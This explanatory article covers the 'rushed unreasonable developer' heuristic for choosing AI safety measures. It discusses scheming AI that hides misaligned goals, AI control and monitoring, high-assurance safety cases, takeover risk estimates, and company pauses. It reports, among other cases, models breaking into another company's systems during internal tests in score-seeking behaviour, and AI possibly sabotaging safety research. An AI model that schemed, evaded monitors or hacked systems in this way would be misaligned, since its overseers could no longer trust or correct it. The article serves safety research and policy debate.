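# The "rushed unreasonable developer" heuristic for choosing AI safety measures

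## To January 2025: why two researchers expected AI companies to pay little for safety

The "rushed unreasonable developer" heuristic is a way of choosing which AI safety measures to research and recommend. Its user imagines advising an AI company that is in a hurry, poor at carrying out safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them, and asks what that company would adopt anyway. On this view, an easy measure that the company accepts can be worth more than a better one that it refuses. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed the idea in January 2025. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, and Greenblatt is its chief scientist. They call the idea a "regime", meaning a set of circumstances to plan for, rather than a heuristic, but they use it as one.

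Both men work on misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, with catastrophic results. They worry most about scheming, in which an AI hides misaligned goals in order to gain power later. A scheming AI would behave well in tests, so good test results are weak evidence that an AI is safe. Much of Redwood's research therefore concerns "control", meaning safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if the AI is scheming. These safeguards use staff time and compute, the computing power for training, running and experimenting on AI models, and they can slow a company's other work. The two researchers use "political will" to mean the willingness of those in charge to accept these demands and delays, and they expected little of it.

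### A plan for dire circumstances

Shlegeris was already planning for bad conditions in early 2023, when he gave a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco on how to align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He imagined a company, Magma, that is close to building AI able to transform the economy. Magma believes that somebody else's AI may cause a catastrophe if Magma holds back, but its own AI may seize power if Magma uses it freely. He discussed which techniques Magma would use with perhaps a year or two to act.

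When he published the transcript, he regretted that his tone had been far too relaxed about the risk of an AI takeover, which he estimated at 10–20% if companies followed such a plan within the next ten years. He asked readers to treat it as a plan for "fairly dire circumstances". He defended it on the grounds that an alignment researcher's job is to help developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, while other people try to keep them out of that situation. He was also growing more hopeful. He thought safety advocates could plausibly aim for coordination that brought the risk down to about 1%, partly by spreading the last stage of automation over a decade instead of a year.

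### The argument over safety cases

The more careful alternative was a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system is acceptably low. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and by 2024 many people in AI safety wanted AI companies to write them too.

Shlegeris questioned the analogy between aircraft and AI in a forum discussion that year. He argued that an aircraft is hard to make safe because it has so many parts, but engineers understand the parts and can test them. An AI system has a simple overall structure, but nobody can interpret its components, and the danger comes from an adversary, either the AI itself or a person misusing it. People had tried to extend safety cases to adversaries, but he thought these attempts were experimental. He did not think information security was a much better model, since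 it too is mostly about managing complexity.

One commenter replied that the failure to rule out an adversarial AI was a "skill issue", and that alignment research exists to acquire the skill. Shlegeris partly agreed, conceding that he had taken for granted that a safety case must treat the AI as an adversary, and that in theory one might not need to. Another commenter defended safety cases on political grounds, arguing that if companies had to demonstrate acceptable risk before going ahead, they would have a reason to pay for safety research and less to gain from racing. A third wanted to impose the requirement at once, while it was easy to meet, so that companies would get used to it. The intention was that when someone later wanted to deploy a far more capable system, they would be unable to meet the requirement without real advances in alignment. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that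 a regulator with wide freedom to decide which arguments are adequate is an easy target for political pressure.

Safety cases also have defenders who care less about regulation. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, has said that working on them improved his thinking, because he had to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in deployment. Greenblatt instead expects that someone who sets out to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons that it is, so he would rather have companies report the risks they see.

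Much of this dispute is about what companies should be required to do. A legal requirement might well improve their conduct, as its advocates say. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt predicted that, in the time available, nobody would impose one and few companies would act as if one existed.

### Four regimes

Shlegeris sorted the possibilities into four regimes, first in a short forum note and then in the essay that made the idea better known. The most cautious is the safety case regime, in which the overall danger would be minimal if every developer behaved that way. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) says a developer in this regime wants the chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment to be less than 1%, and less than 5% if the model tries quite hard to subvert the safety measures. These limits are consistent if only a model that tries will escape, since a 5% chance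 of success for each model that tries keeps the total under 1% as long as the chance of trying is below one in five. Shlegeris thought competition would probably keep companies from holding to this standard.

The next regime is the rushed reasonable developer, a company that shares the adviser's concern about risk and would like to err on the side of caution, but has to move fast because of competition or other constraints. The rushed unreasonable developer is just as rushed but doesn't share the concern. In the last regime, existential war, the developer is fighting an enemy and considers losing to that enemy as bad as losing control to AI, which justifies much more aggressive choices.

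The two middle regimes call for different advice. A reasonable company will accept some inconvenience if the adviser can show that a measure improves safety enough to justify it, but an unreasonable one will drop the measure as soon as it gets in the way. Shlegeris's scenario of ten concerned employees inside a careless company is set in the unreasonable regime.

### Greenblatt's numbers

On 23 January 2025 Greenblatt published a long argument that companies would not reach the safety case regime in time. He was writing about high-assurance safety cases, which are structured, auditable arguments that an AI system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He took "very unlikely" to mean at most a 0.25% chance, over the whole life of the company, of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He guessed that ordinary moral views would tolerate that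 much risk if the company faced no outside pressure to hurry, though he had some sympathy for a limit of 1%. For comparison, about 0.7% of the world's people die each year, as do about 0.2% of people under 50 in developed countries.

The forecast was about AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task a person could do remotely. He thought there was less than a 20% chance that companies would make a high-assurance safety case for such AI if they built and used it within four years. He also thought that no company was likely to hold off on its own because it lacked one.

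The first obstacle was security, because a company cannot vouch for the safety of a model that someone else may steal and run without safeguards. Greenblatt thought the case would very likely need "SL5", the highest level on a scale by the research organisation RAND. SL5 means protecting the model against the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. He did not expect any company to manage that in four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

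The second was scheming, for which he worked through an example. If the model's design, the experiments on deliberately misaligned models and the observed behaviour all pointed away from scheming, he could imagine his estimate falling to about 3%. He gave that outcome a likelihood of around 15%. The company would still have to get from 3% to 0.25%. In odds, 3% is about 1:32 and 0.25% is 1:399, a difference of a factor of about 12. The company would therefore need further evidence that is about twelve times likelier if the model is safe than if it is not, or safeguards that cut the danger by as much. Greenblatt's figure is 13:1, which brings the risk to 0.24%, just inside the limit.

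Control was the obvious place to look for such a factor, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at any cost a competitive company could bear, and a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction would be. A tenfold reduction would not be enough anyway, because it would lower 3% only to 0.31%.

These inputs are one expert's judgements, and the result is sensitive to the limit. If the limit is 1% instead of 0.25%, the company in the example needs a factor of only about three, which Greenblatt thought was more likely than not achievable. Raising the limit does less to relax the security requirement, since he thought that even a case for 5% risk would probably need SL5.

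He then considered whether AI could do the missing work. He generously assumed that a company would have one year with AI that triples the pace of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten, and would lose half of the benefit to delays and friction. That yields about six extra years of progress, but five of them come from the more powerful AI, and the company would first need good reason to believe that this AI was not sabotaging the safety research.

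A company that cannot make the case could still stop and wait. Greenblatt expected the wait to last many years and leave the company unable to compete, unless governments or a strong agreement stopped everyone else too. He noted that few companies had publicly accepted that slowing down might be right, and that none had committed to it in a way its employees could enforce. He expected a company to carry on even if it thought it was creating a 5% existential risk every year. He thought some would pause if their leaders believed the risk was above 50%, or if somebody caught a model in the act of misbehaving.

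Greenblatt also thought that a more responsible company often should not pause. Even if it could not prove its powerful AI safe, it might use that AI to reduce the danger from less careful rivals, and it would lose that chance by stopping. He would think less of Anthropic's judgement if he came to believe that the company, which develops the Claude models, would stop for lack of such proof. The problem with this reasoning is that any company can apply it to itself, and he expected the leaders of less responsible companies to do so. He concluded that, if time is short, researchers should plan for one of the two rushed regimes and prefer tests that could produce clear evidence of danger to tests that are useful only in a safety case.

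Shlegeris gave two reasons why so much of the field had planned for patient companies. Employees of AI companies do not want to make their employer look reckless by admitting how little delay it would tolerate. People outside the companies keep quiet for tactical reasons. They fear that openly discussing measures that demand little of companies will shift what counts as acceptable, and they hope that making a large demand first, even if it is refused, will make a smaller one seem modest. He offered no survey or other data for this insider's account of why people might keep quiet, and the forecast itself has to rest on what companies do.

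### The forecast against events

Greenblatt's four years run until January 2029, so whether companies can make high-assurance cases remains open. There is more evidence about pausing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Unlike many people, Greenblatt did not take this as a promise to stop. He pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic had yet to write the requirements for the higher levels, and that a footnote allowed it to relax them if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards.

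On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the demanding standard, a "strong argument" that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued, much as Greenblatt had thirteen months earlier, that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible". An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral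 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept some of its commitments to delay. It still promises to hold back its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its frontier rivals can show that their own risks are contained. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The employee who led the rewrite acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop, although the policy had always allowed for revision.

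This is good evidence for Greenblatt's claim that companies would not pause alone for as long as a safety case might take, but weaker evidence about which rushed regime to expect. Anthropic describes itself as a reasonable developer under pressure, but a company that was unwilling to give up much for safety could say the same.

Companies have since paused for shorter periods. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. These pauses are close to the exception Greenblatt had allowed for, in which a model is caught in the act. However, Redwood, which OpenAI brought in as an outside reviewer, described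 the behaviour as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme.

November 2026 was a harder test because no incident forced the decision. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this judgment on the models it expected to build, not the ones it had. Reaching such a threshold might have led to a pause under the 2023 approach. Under the new approach, the company's plan at that point consists of security research, close monitoring of its internal AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review.

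On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 further employees were moving to safety and security work, and that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. It also reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described the decision as proactive. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

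Six weeks is a significant delay, and longer than a wholly unreasonable developer would accept. But it is far shorter than the years Greenblatt thought a high-assurance case would take, and he had predicted that responsible companies would delay a little. His premise about what companies would say in public has proved the least accurate. In January 2025 he wrote that basically no company showed much interest in coordinating with the others. By September 2026, Nolan reported, more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier AI if necessary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. If such a mechanism existed, a company that paused would no longer have to do so alone, and Greenblatt's main reason for expecting it to carry on would be much weaker.

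## January 2025: what ten concerned employees could do inside a careless company

On 28 January 2025, five days after Greenblatt published his forecast, Shlegeris described in *Ten people on the inside* how the rushed unreasonable regime might look from inside an AI company. Ten of the company's employees are seriously worried about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The company as a whole pays lip service to the dangers of AI and occasionally talks about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. But it does not take misalignment risk very seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously.

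Shlegeris imagined the company as a "do-ocracy", in which people who want to do something can usually just do it. Many startups run this way. The ten can implement some safety measures on their own initiative, but they have little political capital and must act cautiously. The company keeps them on because letting them work is easier than firing them.

### Three tasks and two tests

The ten employees have the same options as the safety staff of a responsible company. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, hoping to increase political will. They can take measures that make the company's AI less likely to escape or do other serious harm. Or they can do alignment research aimed at producing a model that people can be as comfortable as possible deferring to.

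Gathering evidence may be harder than it sounds. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a very irresponsible company might stop the ten from publishing, or stop the research altogether, because the results could hurt its interests. But the company might also distrust evidence from anywhere else, and the commenter did not know how to reconcile these two points. Someone else suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks, which would get the evidence out. But if the company traced a leak to the ten, keeping them would no longer be easier than letting them go.

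Shlegeris proposed two tests for the safety measures the ten employees should choose. A measure must use little compute, since the ten have only a small share of the company's. It must also have low compliance overhead, because the company will drop a measure that makes much extra work for people outside the team.

The second test allows measures of any complexity that the ten use only within their own team, but anything closely tied to other people's work probably has to be very simple. An elaborate system that the ten run by themselves might therefore pass where a short checklist that every engineer has to complete would not. Shlegeris said that thinking this through had made him more enthusiastic about control techniques that let one team absorb most of the complexity. He thought many control techniques do this, though not all.

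A commenter added that some safety measures make the product better, for example by catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company has its own reason to keep such measures, but for the same reason it might well have adopted them without the ten employees, who would then have contributed less than it seemed.

### One careless leader or several careless rivals

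The best use of the ten employees also depends on what other companies are doing. In Shlegeris's "irresponsible leader" scenario, a careless company is clearly ahead in AI capabilities. In his "some irresponsible equals" scenario, many companies are deploying powerful AI at the same time and at least some are careless. He thought it pretty plausible that a clear leader would be careless, and very likely that at least one of many companies would be.

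If the leader is careless, a responsible company that has fallen behind could work on making its own AI safer, but that AI is less capable than the leader's and so probably less dangerous. Shlegeris suggested that the company should perhaps prioritise exportable research, meaning safety work that another organisation can adopt with little effort. The ten concerned employees would then bring this research into the leading company.

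If several companies have similarly powerful AI, the responsible ones can use theirs to produce research that reduces risk for everybody, so the ten do not need to duplicate that work. Shlegeris advised them to concentrate on preventing their own company from causing a catastrophe, which people at other companies can't easily do. His reasoning implies that if their company is the leader, the ten should be more reluctant to give up on research that everyone can use, because nobody else would have an AI as capable as theirs.

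A company has to know which situation it is in before it can follow this advice. One commenter found it very hard to imagine an AI company yielding to a leader it thought irresponsible, and noted that rivals' capabilities are partly secret, so a company might not know how far behind it is. The commenter proposed that companies find ways to prove they are ahead without revealing how they got there, perhaps along with enforceable promises to yield if a rival proves it is ahead. Shlegeris was asking for less, since a lagging company can make its research easy for other companies to adopt without dropping out of the race.

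Researchers outside the companies have much the same job in both versions. Shlegeris expected that during the risky period far more people worried about existential risk would work outside the careless company than inside it. Ten employees cannot invent, test and install every safety technique, so outsiders can help most by inventing the techniques and doing much of the testing beforehand. He wanted them to start on techniques that a team with a small budget could use, and said this was an important part of the motivation for Redwood's work on control. He also wanted every major AI developer to have at least a few staff who would work hard on misalignment with minimal resources, because outside research is of little use to a company where nobody wants to adopt it.

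### How much compute the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's compute. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, that is three times as much per person as the average. The obvious starting point is 1%, an equal share. Greenblatt had argued that the figure should be higher because much of what the ten wanted would be plainly reasonable and easy to justify for several reasons. His examples were some monitoring of the company's internal use of AI, training a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models for safety research.

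In a comment, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, started from the same 1% but adjusted it down, guessing 0.3%. He argued that safety researchers are not the kind of team that needs the most compute, and that their work should be less useful to the company than what its other researchers are doing, or those researchers would already be doing it. He could imagine a well-selected group getting about 1%, but he saw no reason to assume that the ten would be well selected.

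If the company spent, say, $10 billion a year on compute, 3% would be $300 million, 1% would be $100 million and 0.3% would be $30 million. Shah did not think the disagreement among these estimates mattered much, because he believed a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

Another commenter doubted that a company in a hurry would take as much as 3% away from its priorities and give it to people working on something it did not care about. The commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its alignment researchers in 2023. That July, OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work.

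The commenter's comparison is plausible because OpenAI's 20% was a share of the compute it had in July 2023, and leading companies have been adding compute quickly. If the promise meant a fifth of that capacity running for all four years, 3% of the company's total would exceed it once the total had grown to about seven times its 2023 level, which takes less than two years if compute triples annually. If the promise meant a fixed quantity spread evenly over the four years, it came to 5% of the 2023 amount per year, and 3% of the total would exceed that once the total had grown by two-thirds.

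OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. Later that year, the company told US senators that its compute commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still honoring that commitment. Critics replied that the original announcement was specifically about superintelligence alignment, and that the team had never received the promised share of compute. The commitment set no amount for any year before 2027, so its wording did allow the company to wait. This is only one case, but it counts against the higher estimates, because the Superalignment team had a public promise and one of OpenAI's founders as a co-leader, and the ten employees would have neither.

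### Whether a useful measure can leave other people alone

Shah objected mainly to the second test. He wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that do not make anyone's workflow harder, and he expected that Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complex production systems are and how many constraints they must meet. Another commenter agreed, explaining that most things in a busy company barely work. People get something running and move on, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

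Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience at Google, which has more complicated production systems than most companies. He also said he was mostly imagining measures for internal deployments, meaning the company's own use of its AI. An internal tool does not have to satisfy millions of customers, so there is less for a safety measure to break.

Shah conceded that he could imagine the ten reviewing internal AI use after the fact. That would still make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and the ten could combine it with analyses the company found useful for its own purposes. He also allowed that his objection would weaken if the company was an extreme do-ocracy, for instance one willing to ignore laws. Shlegeris asked which laws he thought would get in the way of internal measures.

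They came closer to agreeing about what kind of people the ten would need to be. Shah doubted that ten randomly chosen AGI safety researchers would accomplish much, though he thought a really well-selected ten might do something. Shlegeris accepted that at least some of the ten would need serious hustle and political savvy, which he called atypical among AI safety people but not totally absent. The scenario is therefore more demanding than its title suggests, because ten employees who worry about misalignment may not have those skills.

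The company's size is also in some tension with its culture, because the compute estimates assume around 1,000 researchers, but people are most free to act without permission in small companies. One commenter thought that silos, in which teams do not share information, would cause massive trouble even for measures that need few resources. If the ten cannot see what other teams are doing, they have to persuade somebody in each team to check it for them. Shah answered that silos can arise without anyone setting them up, because information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation with more than 1,000 people. He had already counted having to pester colleagues for information among the ways safety measures make work harder.

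The same commenter thought the company might decide that people who worry about misalignment constantly cause problems, and stop hiring them. Shlegeris answers most difficulties of this kind by saying the ten should be careful not to cause problems. But they cannot control what their predecessors did or what similar employees do elsewhere. Successfully obstructing something dangerous also gives the company more reason not to replace them when they leave.

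The commenter's last worry was that, if AI can do most of the work, a tiny trusted group might be able to build superintelligence in secret while the rest of the company carries on as before. Leaders might do this because they feared leaks or wanted to seize power. The ten could then have a good budget, friendly colleagues and well-run safeguards on every project except the secret one. None of Shlegeris's advice covers this case, because both of his tests depend on the ten being close enough to the dangerous work to do something about it.

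### Evidence from Google DeepMind

Shah returned to the subject of complexity in an interview that the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He explained why it is so hard to change one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The company has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on a single system. The model must follow instructions, behave safely, answer quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred requirements in all. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others.

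As a result, the company can do only a few things for safety at once, even though staff know of many that would help. Shah advised people who want to influence an AI company to think of it as "apathetic" rather than adversarial. He did not mean this literally, and said that DeepMind does care and had voluntarily funded an AGI safety team since well before he joined. But because everyone is busy, he said, outsiders should explain exactly what the company needs to do and why it will not harm its other priorities.

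This is close to Shlegeris's advice, but it comes from inside a company that Shah regards as reasonable. It suggests that low compliance overhead matters even where leaders share the adviser's concern, because safety measures are limited by opportunities to change the model as well as by goodwill. It also suggests that the long argument about compute was about the less important limit, since another 2% of the company's compute would not help the ten employees much if the people responsible for the model had no time to handle their request.

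Hiring on Shah's team had changed accordingly. He said the team had plenty of ideas, but implementing them was harder because there was so much to check. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. It wanted more software engineering relative to machine learning research, though research judgement still mattered.

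Shah thought that his description probably fitted most AI companies, but he is a manager at only one and offered no comparison with others. Shlegeris had already argued that Google is unusually complicated. Shah's testimony is stronger on exportable research, where he could say what his own team had used. Asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, he named Redwood's work on control. The company had always planned to monitor its AI systems, and Redwood supplied a way to evaluate how well different monitoring arrangements would work, including a distinction between models that the company can trust and models that it cannot. The work was easy to adopt because it supported an existing plan and required no change to Gemini.

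### Two measures put to the tests

After-the-fact review of internal AI use does fairly well on both tests. The ten can lower its cost by reviewing a smaller share of the records or using a cheaper model to read them, and they can do most of the work themselves. They still need access to the records, which is difficult if every team keeps its own, and somebody outside the team has to respond when they find something alarming. These burdens are real but fall on other people only occasionally. The review may discover harm too late to prevent it, but the discovery would be concrete evidence that might increase political will. Shah also told Wiblin that Google DeepMind would probably rely on control-style arguments in the medium term to show that its internal use of Gemini is safe from misalignment.

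Filtering training data is a harder case. In September 2025 Redwood published what it called an initial narrow proposal for the data developers should filter out to reduce risk from misaligned AI. Shah gave two reasons for removing writing about alignment from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. A model trained on a lot of text about malicious AI may be more likely to adopt that character after a badly designed later stage of training or an unlucky prompt. And if a model turns out to be misaligned, detailed knowledge of the planned safeguards will make them easier for it to evade.

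Filtering need not use much compute. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about a third as much compute to read text as to train on it. If the ten employees used a filtering model one-hundredth the size of the model in training, reading the entire collection once would add about 0.33% to the training run's compute. They could use far less by running the filtering model only on documents that match a keyword search.

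But the collection belongs to another team, which will want to know whether the filter also removes text that makes the model good at programming or computer security. A convincing test would be to train two smaller models, one with the filter and one without, and compare them. If each took 1% as much computation as the full run, the comparison would take 2%, or six times as much as the filtering. It would also take up the other team's time, which the ten have less power to obtain. By Shlegeris's standard, the proposal would probably have to be very simple, such as a short, fixed list of documents to leave out. Outside researchers could prepare the list and run the comparison on their own models, which would make the proposal exportable.

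The ten would also need to be confident that they were asking for the right thing. Shah recalled that two or three years before the interview, people were keen to add more alignment research to the training data so that AI would be better at helping with it. Opinion has since nearly reversed. He told this story to explain why he distrusts firm safety commitments, but it also applies to a team with little influence. If the team had used up that influence in 2023 on getting alignment research into the training data, it could hardly come back in 2025 to ask for the research to be removed.

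Filtering has an advantage over review because the ten have to persuade the company only once for each pretraining run, and the effect then stays with the model wherever the company uses it. The ten couldn't review a secret project that shut them out, but if the project started from the filtered model, it would still be using a model that wasn't trained on those documents.

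## October 2025 to July 2026: cheap measures weighed against better plans, and the charge of defeatism

The ten employees have to work with their company as it is, but a researcher choosing a project can either prepare measures for a careless company or try to make companies and governments less careless. In October 2025 Greenblatt set out a way to compare these two options.

### Five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) described five plans, labeled A to E in descending order of political will. More political will gives a developer more lead time, which is time it can spend on safety before a competitor overtakes it.

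Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities grow slowly and under control. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for concentrated safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then makes a fast and possibly "janky" handoff, in which AIs take over managing further AI development. Under Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest in safety, and a small internal team with limited compute, much like the ten employees, does what research it can and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the main task is to increase political will.

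Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He also estimated the probability of each plan, and concluded from these probabilities and risks that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D. This makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

His two extreme estimates help explain the focus on the middle plans. Under Plan A, even flawless technical work could remove only seven percentage points of risk, and only if governments had already agreed to cooperate. Under Plan E, the risk to be removed is 75 points, but almost nobody is in a position to reduce it. Plans C and D leave more risk than Plan A, and under each, somebody inside a company is trying to reduce it.

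### What a cheap measure is worth

The total risk is the sum of each plan's probability times the risk under that plan. Write p(D) for the probability of Plan D and r(D) for the risk of takeover under it, and likewise for the other plans. A measure that cuts the risk within Plan D by an amount d saves p(D) × d. Persuading a company to be more careful moves some probability, x, from Plan D to Plan C, and saves x × (r(D) − r(C)). The two are worth the same when

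x = p(D) × d / (r(D) − r(C)).

Suppose, for illustration, that Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, and that the risk is 50% under Plan D and 25% under Plan C. A measure that needs few resources and cuts the risk under Plan D from 50% to 45% lowers the overall risk by two percentage points (40% of five). To get the same reduction, persuasion would have to move eight percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C.

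The measure closes a fifth of the gap in risk between the two plans, so persuasion has to move a fifth of Plan D's probability to the other plan to match it, however likely Plan D is. Two people can therefore disagree about how likely a careless company is and still agree about which kind of work would do more good, as long as they agree on what fraction of the gap a measure would close and what fraction of careless companies someone could persuade.

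The calculation leaves out how much effort each change would take. A few engineers might manage the five-point cut, while the eight-point shift might take a national campaign, or might happen without any effort after one alarming incident. The calculation also treats the two kinds of work as independent. If both succeed, the total saving is 3.6 points instead of four, because some of the probability has moved out of the plan that the measure improves. That overlap is small, and it matters more that either kind of work can help or hinder the other. A low-effort test that catches a model misbehaving might frighten a company's leaders into adopting Plan C, but a low-effort safeguard might convince them that they don't need Plan C.

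### A plan for the best case

In July 2026 Greenblatt co-wrote a far more ambitious plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by six authors including Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's group had previously published *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction, though the group thinks it "plausible enough to aim for". In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

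Kokotajlo explained the deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month. Under the deal, the two countries forbid the explosive progress that would follow if AI took over AI research. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check for dangerous practices and other companies and countries can catch up. The countries also arrange for data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, because a renewed race might otherwise start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

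The scenario has its own set of lettered plans, and they do not quite match the earlier ones.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI Futures Project, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation allows ten years of safety work | A US–China deal delays superintelligence to 2040 |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | The US slows down a little and tries to sabotage Chinese AI |
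| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months | The US slows down by a few months at most, to stay ahead of China |
| D | A small team works inside a company with little interest | Companies race as fast as they can |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | No separate plan |
| S | No such plan | Governments shut down the development of superintelligence |

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors think there is a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, roughly double Greenblatt's 7%, which covers only the risk of an AI takeover. If companies keep racing, Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control.

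These figures allow a rough version of the earlier comparison, assuming that "more likely than not" means a 50% risk from racing, and that racing is the only alternative to Plan A and has a 95% chance of happening. A cheap measure that cut the risk from racing by ten percentage points would then cut overall risk by 9.5 points. Plan A is 35 points safer than racing, so campaigners would have to raise its probability by about 27 points to achieve the same reduction, which is more than the authors' highest estimate of that probability. If racing carries an 80% risk, the required increase falls to about 15 points. It would be smaller still if the risk from racing included war and dictatorship, as the 15% risk for Plan A presumably does.

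So cheap measures can be the better choice even on a pessimist's numbers if they reduce the risk by ten percentage points, which nobody has shown they can do. If they reduce it by only one point, making Plan A three points more likely would do more good.

### Whether expecting little produces little

Several objections to planning around careless companies can be grouped under "defeatism", though the people who raise them generally use other words. One is that low expectations help produce low political will. If every adviser asks only for what a company will accept, its leaders never have to refuse a bigger request and may come to think that nothing more is necessary.

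The AI Futures Project team raise a similar objection when they explain why they wrote the scenario. They suspect that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on because each sees himself as the lesser evil. The team agree that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but they don't want to advocate a strategy that is so likely to end in extinction or dictatorship. They would rather advocate something good, and they write that "if enough people do likewise, it can happen."

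The blogger thezvi is blunter in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He replies "Not with that attitude" to people who insist that America or China would never agree, and tells them to work on an alternative if they turn out to be right. He also points out that the US government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. That is a good reason not to treat current political will as fixed, although it doesn't show that advocacy raised it.

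The scenario and thezvi both discussed what people should call for in public, and neither was criticising Redwood. The objection is strongest when applied to public statements, because a prominent forecaster who keeps saying that companies will do very little may well reduce the pressure on them to do more. A team that builds a cheap monitoring system seems less likely to have that effect.

Greenblatt seems to favour doing both. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he wrote that Plan A "isn't likely to happen, but pushing for something like this seems worthwhile". He added that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments implemented the rest badly. Shlegeris praised the scenario as the best summary of the range of possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe, which is compatible with expecting one of the worse plans. Kokotajlo's defence does not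 depend on the odds. He told Axios, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen.

Planning for a bad case need not mean endorsing it either. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen also drafted a roadmap for a responsible company under Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives its assumptions: the company leads by one to twelve months, and its leaders will accept very costly delays but by default lean towards going ahead. Even if the company follows the roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to act much less reasonably. Under the roadmap, the company also uses its AI to make Plans A and B more likely, for example by developing technology to verify international agreements and by demonstrating the risks to governments.

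### Whether cheap measures make a careless company look safe

A company might also point to its undemanding safeguards as a reason to carry on. People who favour such safeguards worry about this, as do people who don't. The essay *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* argues for alignment methods that require developers to give up little for safety (a low "tax"). Its author hesitated to publish it because promising but untested plans are "an excuse for capabilities to progress at full speed ahead", and put the chance of doom at around 50% even if the plans were as promising as they seemed.

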